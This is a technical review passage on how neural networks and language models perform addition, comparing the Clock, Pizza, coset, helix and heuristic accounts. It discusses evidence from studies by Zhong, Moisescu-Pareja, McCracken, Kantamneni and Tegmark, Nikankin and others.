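Three more circles in Model A explain how it gets the remaining sums right. Each of the main rings has a companion with twice its frequency. Numbers that are opposite on the main ring lie close together on the companion, because doubling a difference of 180° gives a full turn. Zhong and colleagues found that each companion contributes approximately

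−cos(w(a − b)) cos(w(a + b − c))

to the logit for c, where w still belongs to the main ring. For opposite numbers, cos(w(a − b)) is −1 and the contribution is as helpful as it can be. For equal numbers it counts against the correct answer, but there the main ring is at its strongest.

Model A gets every sum right with all six circles, but only 16.7% with the three companions alone. The researchers conclude that the companions hardly matter in the finished network, since accuracy is still 99.7% with only the main circles. This is higher than the 91.4% from circle isolation, presumably because here they deleted only the companions and kept the rest of the embedding. The companions matter more early in training. In a network that had made 600 passes through the data, deleting one of them lowered accuracy from 99.7% to 97.9%.

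Yip and colleagues found the same contribution inside the neurons. In about 84% of neurons across their well-behaved networks, the second-strongest wave had twice the frequency of the strongest. This second wave affected the logits much more than you would expect from its effect on accuracy. When they fitted both formulas to all the logits of their main network, the Clock formula explained 98% of the variance and the Pizza formula only 86%, even though the network had constant attention and used the Pizza's method.

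To find the cause, they split each ReLU into a linear half and an absolute-value half, ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2. The absolute-value half alone behaved like a Pizza. The Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance, while the Clock formula explained 85%. The linear half supplies most of the correction.

A small calculation shows why the correction makes a Pizza look like a Clock. Suppose the companion has 0.4 times the strength of the main ring. The factor in front of cos(w(a + b − c)) is then

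|cos(w(a − b)/2)| − 0.4 cos(w(a − b)).

With the companion, the factor is 0.6 for equal numbers, 0.71 for numbers a quarter-turn apart and 0.4 for opposite numbers. Without it, the values would be 1, 0.71 and 0. The companion makes the factor vary less, which brings it closer to the constant factor in the Clock formula.

This weakens the case for inferring an algorithm from the logits. Nanda's team found that the Clock formula explained 95% of the variance in their network's logits. But the formula can explain even more of the variance in a network that averages points, so this result doesn't rule out the Pizza algorithm. The fit in Model A avoids the problem because isolating a circle also removes its companion. Comparing the formulas is therefore most informative one circle at a time.

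### How attention and width affect the choice

Model A and Model B are the two ends of a scale. Zhong and colleagues trained networks in between by mixing the two kinds of attention:

attention used = α × learned attention + (1 − α) × constant attention.

They call α the attention rate. It is 0 in Model A and 1 in Model B. They trained many one-layer transformers with random attention rates and classified the circular ones by gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance. At a fixed width of 128, models with low attention rates mostly learned the Pizza algorithm and those with high rates mostly learned the Clock, with a fairly sharp change between them.

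They then varied the width from 32 to 512. Wider networks needed a higher attention rate before the Clock took over, and the boundary between the two algorithms was close to a straight line. The researchers think this happens because widening a network makes its linear layers more powerful, while each attention weight remains a single number. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it separately.

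The trend suggested that a wide enough network might learn the Pizza even with ordinary attention (α = 1). Training transformers of width 1,024 in this setting produced, after several attempts, one with a distance irrelevance of 0.156 and a gradient symmetricity of 0.995. This network is more informative than Model A in one respect, because nothing in its design forced the gradients to be symmetric. The symmetry must have come from training. But this is one network picked from several, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

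Some networks fell between the two groups. The researchers suggest that these networks could use the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others. The algorithm may also change during training. In one network with ordinary attention, a Pizza-like pattern appeared early and gradually faded.

How a network combines the two embeddings also matters. In simple networks without attention, adding the embeddings before the first layer often led to the Pizza algorithm, while concatenating them usually gave a very high distance irrelevance, like a Clock's. The logit patterns in the networks that concatenated resembled the Clock's but did not match them, and Zhong and colleagues left them unexplained.

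Sager, Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, studied networks of this second kind. They trained multi-layer perceptrons on addition modulo 31, with the two inputs side by side, and compared many training methods. All the methods that led to correct answers on unseen sums produced the same computation with added angles, and none produced the Pizza algorithm. The number of neurons involved did vary. With standard training, about 154 of the 256 neurons in the first layer accounted for most of the computation. When the researchers gave every neuron a training signal of equal strength, the number rose to 254, but accuracy on unseen sums fell by about two percentage points. The number of neurons in use is therefore a poor guide to which algorithm a network has learned.

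Nobody could have predicted these differences from the embeddings, because Model A and Model B both had clean rings with the numbers in regular order and both passed the circularity test. All the tests that distinguished the models used the later layers or the logits. The claim that the models use two different algorithms is now in dispute, since Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues have reanalysed both of the original models and argue that they add in the same way.

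## The dispute over whether Clock and Pizza are different algorithms

The two networks of Zhong and colleagues seemed to refute the universality hypothesis, the idea that networks trained on the same data arrive at similar internal solutions. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues disputed this at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. They argue that both networks start by adding points on a circle, as the Pizza algorithm does, and that the Clock algorithm is possible in theory but doesn't arise in ordinary training. Their evidence about the first step is good, but whether a shared first step makes the two algorithms the same depends on what counts as an algorithm.

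### Simple neurons, discs and tori

A hidden neuron adds up its weighted inputs, which gives its preactivation, and then applies the ReLU. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues call a neuron simple if its preactivation for the inputs a and b is

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ),

where the phases φ and ψ differ from neuron to neuron. They take all the neurons of one frequency together, so that each pair (a, b) becomes a point with one coordinate per neuron, and look at the shape these points form.

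If φ = ψ in every neuron, the preactivation equals

(cos wa + cos wb) cos φ − (sin wa + sin wb) sin φ.

The two brackets are the coordinates of the sum of the two points on the circle, which is twice the midpoint that the Pizza algorithm uses. The pairs therefore lie in a plane, however many neurons there are, and they fill a disc in that plane. Pairs of equal numbers lie on the rim, while pairs whose points are opposite each other on the circle lie at the centre.

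If the phases are independent, the neurons preserve all four of cos wa, sin wa, cos wb and sin wb. These values give a position on one circle for a and on another for b, which together define a point on a torus in four dimensions. On a clock dial, 10 + 4 and 11 + 5 both map to the centre of the disc, but they map to different points on the torus.

Real phases can fall between these extremes. If a neuron's two phases differ by 2d, a fraction cos² d of its variance lies in the disc's plane and a fraction sin² d lies outside it. If the phases are independent, the variance splits evenly on average, so each of the four principal components holds 25%.

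The phases also affect the logits. Suppose each neuron's output weight for the answer c is cos(wc + φ + ψ). For neurons whose phases differ by 2d, the integral that Yip and colleagues used for the Pizza gives a combined logit proportional to

|cos(w(a − b)/2 − d)| cos(w(a + b − c)).

With d = 0, this is the Pizza formula. With independent phases, the first factor averages 2/π for every pair, which leaves the Clock formula. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a ReLU network built with independent phases gives the right answer with probability approaching 1 as the network widens. A network can therefore produce the Clock's logits without a layer that multiplies the two embeddings.

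This probably explains the networks of Sager and colleagues, which receive their two inputs side by side. The networks' distance irrelevance was between 0.976 and 0.990, even higher than that of Zhong's Clock. Adding the Pizza formula to the Clock formula improved the explained variance of their logits by at most 0.0012, compared with 0.19 for artificial Pizza logits and 0.001 for noise. These networks are Clocks if judged by their logits. But they can't compute the Clock's products before the first ReLU, because a linear layer can't multiply its inputs together.

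### Evidence for a shared first step

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded Zhong and colleagues' two published networks and computed the principal components of the preactivations, one frequency at a time. They plotted the neurons at k = 17 for the Pizza network (Model A) and at k = 21 for the Clock network (Model B). Both plots show a disc, and the first two components hold more than 99% of the variance in each. If the neurons are simple, this means each neuron's two phases typically differ by no more than about 11°.

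An ideal Clock would instead produce a ring, because its hidden layer would receive the angle of a + b, and all 59 pairs with the same sum would land on one point. The disc is therefore strong evidence that Model B's attention layer doesn't simply add angles at this frequency. In both networks, the neurons' total activity after the ReLU was also highest when a = b and fell as the numbers moved apart. Zhong and colleagues had treated this dependence on a − b as the distinguishing feature of a Pizza.

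They then trained 703 networks of each of four designs on addition modulo 59. Two designs were transformers, with constant or learned attention. The other two had no attention, and either added the embeddings or concatenated them. For every neuron, the researchers recorded the pair (a, b) that gave the strongest response. If a neuron's two phases are equal, this pair lies on the line a = b. The pairs lay exactly on that line in the networks that add embeddings, close to it in both kinds of transformer, and scattered across the grid of possible pairs in the networks that concatenate embeddings.

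Loop counts gave similar results in networks with one, two and three hidden layers, with 100 random seeds for each. The first hidden layer usually formed a disc in three of the designs and a torus in the networks that join embeddings end to end. The discs tended to become circles in later layers. Networks with learned attention had slightly fewer discs than those with constant attention.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also recalculated Zhong's two scores, using every input pair for distance irrelevance and all 59³ combinations of a, b and c for gradient symmetricity. Gradient symmetricity separated the two kinds of attention better than distance irrelevance did, but neither score separated them completely because the ranges overlapped. They think the scores mainly detect whether a neuron's two phases are equal.

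### What the evidence leaves open

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues prove that simple neurons produce a disc or a torus but never a Clock. This follows almost immediately from the definition of a simple neuron, because a wave in a plus a wave in b contains no product of the two. The argument against the Clock therefore depends on whether the neurons in trained networks are simple.

The best evidence that Clock and Pizza are the same algorithm comes from McCracken and colleagues. They replaced first-layer neurons with fitted simple neurons in networks of one to four hidden layers, and accuracy stayed at 100% over a wide range of training settings. The fits were better in wider networks. In deeper transformers, fitting the layers after the first also required waves in a + b.

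But Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues did find exceptions in the first layer of transformers with learned attention, where a few neurons combine a simple wave with a second-order one, which depends on a + b. They describe attention as a nonlinearity too weak to give every neuron such a term. This is a reasonable account of a network that mostly adds points and multiplies a little, but it doesn't support the claim that the Clock's multiplication never occurs.

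Networks can also solve the task without simple neurons. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves that idealised ReLU networks approach perfect accuracy as they get wider, even when their input weights follow square waves instead of cosines.

Products found before the ReLU are stronger evidence for a Clock than products found after it, because the ReLU creates products by itself. After the ReLU, a simple neuron with equal phases contains a wave in a + b about half as large as its wave in a. Nanda and colleagues found the angle-addition identities in activations after the ReLU, where they could also appear in a network of simple neurons. Their better evidence is the products they found in two attention heads, which come before the ReLU.

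Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues used the maximum mean discrepancy to measure how much the four designs differ. This measure is zero for identical distributions and grows as they diverge.

| Designs compared | Pair with strongest response | Distance of that pair from a = b | Distance irrelevance | Gradient symmetricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned and constant attention | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.78 |
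| Constant attention and added embeddings | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 1.27 |
| Learned attention and added embeddings | 0.12 | 0.39 | 0.71 | 0.97 |
| Learned attention and embeddings end to end | 0.17 | 0.57 | 1.10 | 1.24 |
| Added embeddings and embeddings end to end | 0.29 | 0.95 | 1.25 | 1.35 |

The two kinds of attention are the closest pair in every column, but every difference in the table is statistically significant. That significance means little, because with samples of thousands of neurons even tiny differences are significant. The 0.78 for gradient symmetricity is stronger evidence of a difference, and it conflicts with the researchers' summary that the two kinds of transformer are very close under all metrics.

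Yet a large distance between two designs doesn't prove that their algorithms differ. Constant attention can only add the embeddings, so it should behave much like the design that adds them directly. But these two are further apart on gradient symmetricity (1.27) than the two kinds of attention are from each other. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues take such distances to imply that the transformers aren't adding vectors, which contradicts their main account, in which adding vectors produces exactly this disc. The distances seem too sensitive to small differences to show whether the algorithms differ.

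The transformers with learned attention were also trained with three times the learning rate and 25 times the weight decay, so the differences between the two kinds of transformer can't be attributed to attention alone. As described earlier, a ring with a small hole can pass for a disc in the loop counts, which could affect how many discs each kind of attention appears to leave in later layers.

The reanalysis shows that Model B isn't the pure Clock that Zhong and colleagues described, but it doesn't yet explain one of their results. When they kept only one circle in Model B, its accuracy didn't depend on a − b. A network that reads the direction of a midpoint should fail on nearly opposite numbers in that test, as Model A did, and an 11° difference between phases wouldn't be enough to prevent those failures.

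### What "the same algorithm" could mean

Two networks that answer every sum correctly compute the same function, even if their internal steps differ. If that meant they used the same algorithm, every correct method of addition would count as the same algorithm.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues come close to this standard when they propose that all four designs compute the same map from a torus to a circle, which takes the angles of a and b to the angle of a + b. In coordinates, the map consists of the angle-addition identities, so it is modular addition written in sines and cosines. Zhong's Clock and Pizza both compute it, at least approximately, but in different steps.

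Comparing the shapes of the hidden layers is more informative. By this standard the two kinds of transformer are alike, since both usually form a disc in the first hidden layer, while the networks that join the embeddings end to end form a torus. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues include the torus in a single account by pointing out that the disc is a linear projection of it. But this projection loses information, since the torus distinguishes 10 + 4 from 11 + 5 and the disc doesn't. A single point is also a linear projection of a torus, so a linear projection between two shapes isn't enough to make the algorithms the same.

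The strictest comparison is between the formulas at each step, specifically whether the vector entering the hidden layer contains products of the two embeddings or only their sum. Zhong and colleagues also drew the distinction this way. The conference abstract *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, by Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, makes the milder claim that both kinds of transformer contain Pizza-like neurons in the first layer and Clock-like terms in later layers and the logits. On that reading, Clock and Pizza are parts of one computation, and it is a mistake to label a whole network as one or the other.

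### The Chinese Remainder Theorem as a common description

McCracken and colleagues propose a more general description that covers all these networks. It starts from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets us work out a number's remainder for a large divisor from its remainders for smaller ones. For example, 91 = 7 × 13, so if a number from 0 to 90 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder picks out a set of evenly spaced numbers, called a coset, and 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 in both sets.

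This exact method does not work when p is prime, because p has no smaller factors. McCracken and colleagues therefore define an approximate coset as a run of neighbours on the ring of one frequency. At p = 59 and k = 17, neighbours differ by 7, so 3, 10 and 17 form an approximate coset around 10. A group of neurons at one frequency raises the logits of the right answer and its neighbours on that ring, while a group at another frequency raises those of the right answer and a different set of neighbours. When the network adds up the logits, the right answer has the highest total because only it is near the top at every frequency.

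They estimate that if a network's frequencies are random, about ln p of them give an even chance that the correct answer's logit exceeds every other by at least 16% of the maximum logit. This is 4.1 for p = 59 and 4.7 for p = 113, so five frequencies would be enough for either. The derivation relies on a rough approximation to the cosine. But the number of frequencies in trained networks grew logarithmically with the modulus, from single digits up to several thousand, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues report nearly the same growth for both kinds of attention.

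Networks tended to use exact cosets when they were available. With modulus 66, frequencies that divide 66 appeared more often than others. At k = 11, for instance, the wave has period 6, so it depends only on the remainder after division by 6.

These results support a common description, but they don't distinguish the Clock from the Pizza. Any method that adds waves of several frequencies needs enough frequencies to rule out wrong answers. The definition of an approximate coset is also broad, because it allows a run of any length, and every wave is positive on an unbroken run of about half its ring. McCracken and colleagues prove that simple neurons fire on approximate cosets, but acknowledge that all sinusoidal functions satisfy the theorem.

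They also accept that very different Pizza or Clock circuits could carry out their scheme, just as different programs can carry out the same search. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished the problem a system solves from the method it uses and from its physical form. In his terms, they place the common solution at the level of the problem. The dispute over Clock and Pizza concerns the method, so their account is compatible with two algorithms. Only the later work of Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues tries to reduce them to one.

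### Rival explanations of networks that multiply permutations

Researchers had already disagreed in a similar way about permutations. A permutation is a rearrangement, such as a shuffle of five cards, and multiplying two permutations means doing one after the other. The 120 possible shuffles of five cards form the group S5.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks learn to combine two shuffles by generalising the Clock. In their proposal, each shuffle corresponds to a matrix, and the network multiplies the two matrices and compares the product with the matrix of each candidate answer. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the method is the Clock.

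Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied the same kind of network on the same task but concluded that it does not multiply matrices. They noticed that most neurons' preactivations take only a few distinct values. One type of neuron sorts each of the two shuffles into one of five classes, which have the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. The two shuffles' values add up to zero if and only if the combined shuffle puts a particular card in a particular place. Because the ReLU also sets negative totals to zero, a partner neuron with the signs reversed detects those cases. There are 25 combinations of card and place, and knowing which ones hold identifies the combined shuffle.

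The earlier explanation had passed serious tests. In one S5 network, the chosen matrices explained more than 99.9% of the variance in the embeddings and output weights. Removing their contribution to the logits raised the loss from nearly zero to about 21, and keeping only that contribution left the loss nearly zero. But the matrices explained only 59% of the variance in the logits, compared with 95% to 98% in networks trained on addition modulo 113. Stander and colleagues also supported their competing account with causal experiments. So ablations can show that a network depends on certain directions and still be consistent with two explanations of how it uses them.

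Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both earlier teams had missed. For S5, the main matrices are four-dimensional, and each one permutes the same five evenly spaced vectors. A neuron's input weight is the projection of one of these vectors onto a fixed direction, so it can take only five values. This explains the matrices in the weights and the neurons' distinct values. The two earlier explanations had each described part of the same mechanism, and the same could be true of Clock and Pizza.

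### Explanations that guarantee an accuracy

Wu and colleagues also set a stricter standard for explanations. If researchers understand a network, they should be able to prove, without trying every input, that it gets most answers right.

Their program uses the explanation to build an idealised version of the network. For each input, the program calculates the smallest lead the right answer could have in the idealised network, and the most the real logits could differ from the ideal ones. If that difference is too small to erase the lead, the real network must be right. A wrong explanation makes the guarantee weaker but not false, because the idealised network will be far from the real one and the calculation accounts for that gap.

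For S5, this check ran three times as fast as trying all 14,400 pairs of shuffles, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Wu and colleagues couldn't obtain any useful guarantee using only the two earlier explanations. Such a guarantee is better evidence than another percentage of explained variance, because it requires the whole explanation to fit together. For the other 55% of networks, the explanation may be incomplete or the bounds may be too loose.

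A guarantee doesn't prove that an explanation is the only correct one, because a different description of the same weights might give an equally good bound. It would still be useful for comparing accounts of Model B. The simple-neuron account and the Clock account each imply an idealised network, and the better account should give a higher guarantee for the same amount of calculation. The substitutions by McCracken and colleagues are a step towards this, but they measure accuracy by running the altered network instead of proving a bound.

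### Looking for the products that angle addition requires

Another strict test is to look for the products themselves before any nonlinearity in the hidden layer could have created them. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, ran this test on a model that generates images by gradually removing noise. The letters A to W stand for the numbers 0 to 22. Given pictures of C and D, the model has to draw F, because 2 + 3 = 5.

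At the position where the answer appears, the attention layer multiplies vectors from the two input pictures by attention weights. With one fixed picture per letter, both the vectors and the weights varied mainly at frequencies 1, 3, 7 and 9. Just before the hidden layer's nonlinearity, the waves in a alone or b alone had largely disappeared, and products of a wave in a and a wave in b dominated.

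Kim and colleagues then checked whether the products had the right signs and sizes. Along the direction for the cosine of the sum at frequency 1, they found

138,910 cos(wa) cos(wb) − 139,849 sin(wa) sin(wb),

which is almost exactly a multiple of cos(w(a + b)). The identities explained between 87% and 96% of the variance along all eight directions, two for each frequency.

They also trained a model on 256 different pictures of each letter. This model needed an extra layer before attention to sort the pictures by letter, and it reached 94% accuracy on unseen pairs. Its ring structure was clear early in the removal of noise and gradually faded. When the researchers put a noisy picture of a wrong letter in the answer position, the model could correct it early on but never from the 20th of the 50 steps onwards. They conclude that the model does the arithmetic first and then refines the picture.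 However, the wrong letter also gets clearer as the noise decreases, which could make it harder to correct for reasons unrelated to arithmetic.

The single-picture model is good evidence that attention can learn to form the Clock's products, contrary to the claim that the Clock doesn't occur in practice. However, Kim and colleagues found their eight directions by running the model with the correct answer supplied, so the search used the sum, although the dominance of products doesn't depend on those directions. The fits show that the products are present, but not that the drawing depends on them. Results from a model that draws letters also don't establish what happens in Model B. To find that out, researchers would have to measure the products at each of Model B's frequencies before the ReLU, remove them, and see which sums it then gets wrong.

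## Addition in language models: the helix, the Clock claim and its rivals

A language model learns to add while learning to predict text, so it may well use a different method from a small network trained only on a table of sums. In February 2025, Kantamneni and Tegmark claimed that three language models nevertheless add with a version of the Clock. They have good evidence that the models place numbers on several circles at once and that addition depends on those circles. Their evidence that the models add by rotating the circles is much weaker, and rival accounts describe the same neurons as applying a collection of rough rules.

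### One line and four circles

Kantamneni and Tegmark gave GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B the 10,000 sums a + b with a and b from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%. The models did considerably worse on bare sums such as "36+59=", so each prompt began with a short instruction. Most of the detailed work is on GPT-J, whose MLP layers are simpler than Llama's.

The researchers model the internal vector at the first number's token as

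h(a) = C B(a),

where B(a) lists the number a itself and then cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for each of the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. Each column of the matrix C is a direction in the model's space, one for each entry in the list. With a single period, the points would wind round an axis as the numbers rise, which is an ordinary helix. With four periods that share one axis, Kantamneni and Tegmark call the figure a generalized helix. The table gives the positions of three numbers on it.

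| Number | Line | Period 100 | Period 10 | Period 5 | Period 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 36 | 129.6° | 216° | 72° | 0° |
| 59 | 59 | 212.4° | 324° | 288° | 180° |
| 95 | 95 | 342° | 180° | 0° | 180° |

In every column, the entries for 36 and 59 add up to the entry for 95, ignoring full turns. A model that could add lengths along the line and angles around each circle would therefore be able to compute 36 + 59.

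The helix formula includes a linear term because GPT-J's first principal component rises almost steadily from 0 to 99. It jumps at 100, which suggests that the model represents three-digit numbers in a different part of its activation space. The periods 2, 5 and 10 come from spikes in the Fourier spectrum. Fu and colleagues later found the same spikes in counts of how often each number occurs in text, so the spectrum is weak evidence for the circles. The case for them depends on what happens when the fitted helix replaces the model's own vector.

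To fit C, Kantamneni and Tegmark reduced the vectors to 100 principal components, used linear regression to find the best columns and mapped the result back to the full space. The reduction loses no information at the first number's token, because a token's vector can't depend on later text and so there are only 100 different vectors to fit.

### Putting the fitted helix into the model

In the prompt 12 + 59, for example, the researchers replaced the vector at 12 with the helix's prediction for 36 and recorded how much the logit for 95 rose. They averaged this rise over 100 pairs of prompts and compared the helix with four alternatives: the real vector for 36, its first nine principal components, the four circles without the line, and a polynomial with the terms a through a⁹. They also ran the comparison on five other tasks. The table shows the largest rise at any layer of GPT-J.

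| Task | Helix | Circles only | Principal components | Polynomial | Real vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 | 8.34 |
| a − 23 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 | 7.45 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 | 5.48 |
| a × 1.5 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 | 7.86 |
| a modulo 2 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| x − a = 0, find x | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 | 6.70 |

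For addition, the helix recovers 86% of the effect of the real vector and the polynomial recovers 37%, although both have nine terms. A polynomial of degree nine can cross zero at most nine times, while a wave of period 10 crosses it 20 times between 0 and 99. The gap is good evidence that the model uses something that repeats quickly.

The controls also support the helix. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order has no effect. A helix fitted to 80% of the numbers still beats the principal components on the other 20%, so the fit isn't just a lookup table. The same fit works at the second number's token. Deleting the helix's directions from the model hurts addition about as much as deleting the whole vector.

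The logit measure is lenient, though, because it records only how far the right answer's logit rises. A patch that also raised the logits for 85 and 94 would score just as well. The alternatives also don't include a plain digit code, which would give each last digit its own freely chosen direction. Such a code would include the waves of periods 10, 5 and 2 as special cases without requiring any circle. If it fit no better than the helix, the circles would be the simpler description.

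The helix does worse than the principal components on three of the tasks: division by 5, multiplication by 1.5 and solving x − a = 0. On division it only ties with the polynomial, which makes sense because the rounded quotient depends mostly on the number's size. The helix recovers 68% of the effect on x − a = 0, which is the most surprising result because the model only has to repeat a number it has just read. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that number vectors probably contain structure that their formula leaves out, but they remain confident that addition uses the helix.

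### A circle that turns only once

A wave of period 100 completes only one cycle between 0 and 99, so it never repeats. Over that range, a cubic curve reproduces about 99% of the sine wave's variation and 92% of the cosine's. Almost any smooth bend in the number line would therefore look like a circle of period 100. In GPT-J, the direction fitted to this sine wave is close to the direction fitted to the straight line, so the two may just describe one slightly curved line.

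Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the curve by fitting a helix of period 100 to all the numbers that don't end in 3, then projecting 3, 13 and so on up to 93 onto it. Each landed roughly where it should, with 93 between 89 and 95. This supports a continuous curve, but any sequence of gradually changing vectors would pass the same test. If the curve has a period of 100, 105 should land at the same angle as 5, but the jump at 100 makes that hard to test in GPT-J.

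Llama-3.1-8B provides better evidence. Feucht and colleagues recovered a period of 100 from the vectors for sums of up to 200, which cover two turns. When they moved the internal sum from "six months after August" into a bare addition prompt, the probabilities of both 14 and 114 rose, and 114 was sometimes the more likely of the two. All the periods they found divide 100, so 14 and 114 occupy the same position on every circle. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model never needs to represent the hundreds digit when it works with months. A bent number line would not explain why 114 in particular became more likely.

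### The proposed Clock

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J adds in four steps:

1. It places a and b on helices at their own tokens.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two helices to the last token.
3. MLP layers 14 to 18, helped by a few heads, turn them into a helix for a + b.
4. MLP layers 19 to 27 and a few more heads turn that helix into logits.

Kantamneni and Tegmark patched attention heads and MLP layers at the last token one by one to find the components involved. They separated each component's direct effect on the logits from the effect that passes through later layers. Twenty of the 448 attention heads had 84% of the effect of all of them together. Eleven of these heads mainly carry the helices for a and b, and later layers use their output. Five late heads send the helix for a + b straight to the logits. The other four, in layers 15 to 18, do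 some of both, and Kantamneni and Tegmark think they may help to form the sum. Replacing the heads' outputs with the corresponding helices preserved almost 80% of the 20 heads' effect.

The MLP layers matter more. Eleven of the 28 together produce 95% of the effect of all 28. From layer 14 to layer 18, a helix for a + b fits their output increasingly well, and most of their effect passes through later layers. From layer 19 on, the fit gets worse and more of the effect goes directly to the logits. Kantamneni and Tegmark put the boundary between building the sum and reading it out between layers 18 and 19.

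They also looked at single neurons. With 4,587 neurons left running, about 1% of the total, and every other neuron set to its average, GPT-J still answered 80% of the prompts. They modelled the input to each of these neurons as

Σ cₜ t + Σ cₜ,ₚ cos(2π(t − dₜ,ₚ)/P),

where t stands in turn for a, b and a + b, and P for each of the four periods. The strengths c and shifts d give 27 adjustable numbers per neuron, fitted to 10,000 sums. Replacing the neurons' real inputs with the fitted ones preserved about three quarters of the performance. In layers 14 to 18, the neurons respond mainly to waves in a and b separately. In the later layers, they respond mainly to waves in a + b.

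### From a helix for the sum to a method of adding

At some layers, a nine-term helix for a + b describes the last token's representation better than 27 principal components do. This is strong evidence that the model represents the sum as a helix. Kantamneni and Tegmark consider this helix central to the Clock algorithm and take it as compelling evidence that all three models use the algorithm.

Finding a helix for the sum at the last token doesn't show how the model added. Suppose the MLP layers contained a table with 10,000 entries, one for each pair of numbers, and each entry wrote the helix for the correct sum into the residual stream. The fit at the last token would be perfect, even though the model had not added any angles. A table of that size is not a serious proposal for GPT-J, but smaller tables for the last digit are, and they would pass the same test.

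Kantamneni and Tegmark concede most of this. They have shown which components turn the helices for a and b into one for a + b, but don't know exactly how. They suspect that the model uses the angle-addition identities, but couldn't isolate that computation. They also warn that the Clock may be only one of several methods working together. In Llama, the sum's helix has a weaker effect than in the other two models, and they think Llama probably uses a modified algorithm. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that all three models use the Clock.

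The neuron fits may even be evidence against the Clock. In the account by McCracken and colleagues, a "simple" neuron receives a wave in a plus a wave in b, and the Pizza algorithm needs only this sum. The neuron's nonlinearity then creates waves in a + b without an earlier multiplication. If GPT-J's early neurons respond to a and b at the same phase, their input depends on the midpoint between the two numbers' points on the circle, as in the Pizza. Comparing the fitted shifts for a and b would be a natural way to check this.

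Kantamneni and Tegmark also offer a reason why a model would use circles rather than a number line. They fitted a line to GPT-J's number vectors with an R² of 0.997 and added numbers by adding positions along it. For sums below 100, this gave the right answer less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J itself was right more than 80% of the time. An R² of 0.997 over the numbers 0 to 99 leaves a typical error of about 1.6 in each number, so the sum of two will usually be off by more than half a unit and round to the wrong integer. This is a good argument against adding along one line, but any exact method for the last digit would solve the problem, whether or not it used angles.

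GPT-J's mistakes don't settle the question either. When it gave a wrong number, the answer was 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%. Kantamneni and Tegmark first suspected a failure to carry, as in written addition, but answers that were 10 too low were no more common when the last digits added up to more than 10. They think the errors arise when the model converts the sum's helix into logits. The logits rise and fall with a period of 10, so answers 10 away from the right one also score highly. They also tend to be higher for smaller numbers, which favours the answer that is 10 too low. This explanation is plausible, but any model that handles a number's last digit separately from its size would tend to make such mistakes.

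### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had already described GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B quite differently, so the disagreement isn't due to studying different models. They also studied Llama 3 8B and 70B, and all four basic operations. They conclude that each important neuron applies a rough rule to the numbers, and that many such rules together favour the right answer. On this account, the models neither follow a general algorithm nor memorise every answer.

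For 226 − 68, for example, a neuron in layer 24 of Llama 3 8B becomes active when the result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond when the first number is even, when the result leaves a certain remainder after division, or when one of the numbers falls in some interval. Each adds a little to the logit for 158. Neurons that respond to only one of the two numbers often pass information to later layers instead of raising the logits of particular answers.

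Nikankin and colleagues found that about 200 neurons per layer, roughly 1.5%, were enough for the second half of Llama 3 8B to do arithmetic. About 45% of the neurons important for each operation were important only for that one. The researchers looked at activation patterns, listed types of rules, and counted a neuron as following a rule if at least about 60% of the relevant prompts overlapped. By this standard, 91% of the neurons followed at least one rule. The figure depends on a fairly loose threshold and on categories chosen by people, a limitation they acknowledge.

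Their ablations give the rules some causal support. Switching off all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on the matching prompts by 29 points on average, from about 95%, and lowered it less on other prompts. They then switched off neurons chosen for each prompt using only the rules that should apply to it. This lowered accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons whose rules didn't apply.

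Neurons whose rules don't apply make an easy baseline for the second comparison, because switching off a neuron that is silent on a prompt changes nothing. The result confirms that the rules predict when neurons are active and that active neurons contribute to the answer, but a neuron that responds to an angle on a circle could pass the same test.

Nikankin and colleagues expected wrong answers to occur when too few rules applied, but the 50 prompts that Llama got wrong had more matching neurons on average than the 50 it got right. In total, though, those neurons gave the right answer slightly less support. In Pythia, they traced the rules back to training step 23,000 of 143,000, the earliest checkpoint with good arithmetic. Switching off 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero throughout this period, so they found no sign that the model had first used a different method.

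### Last digits and rough sizes in Claude 3.5 Haiku

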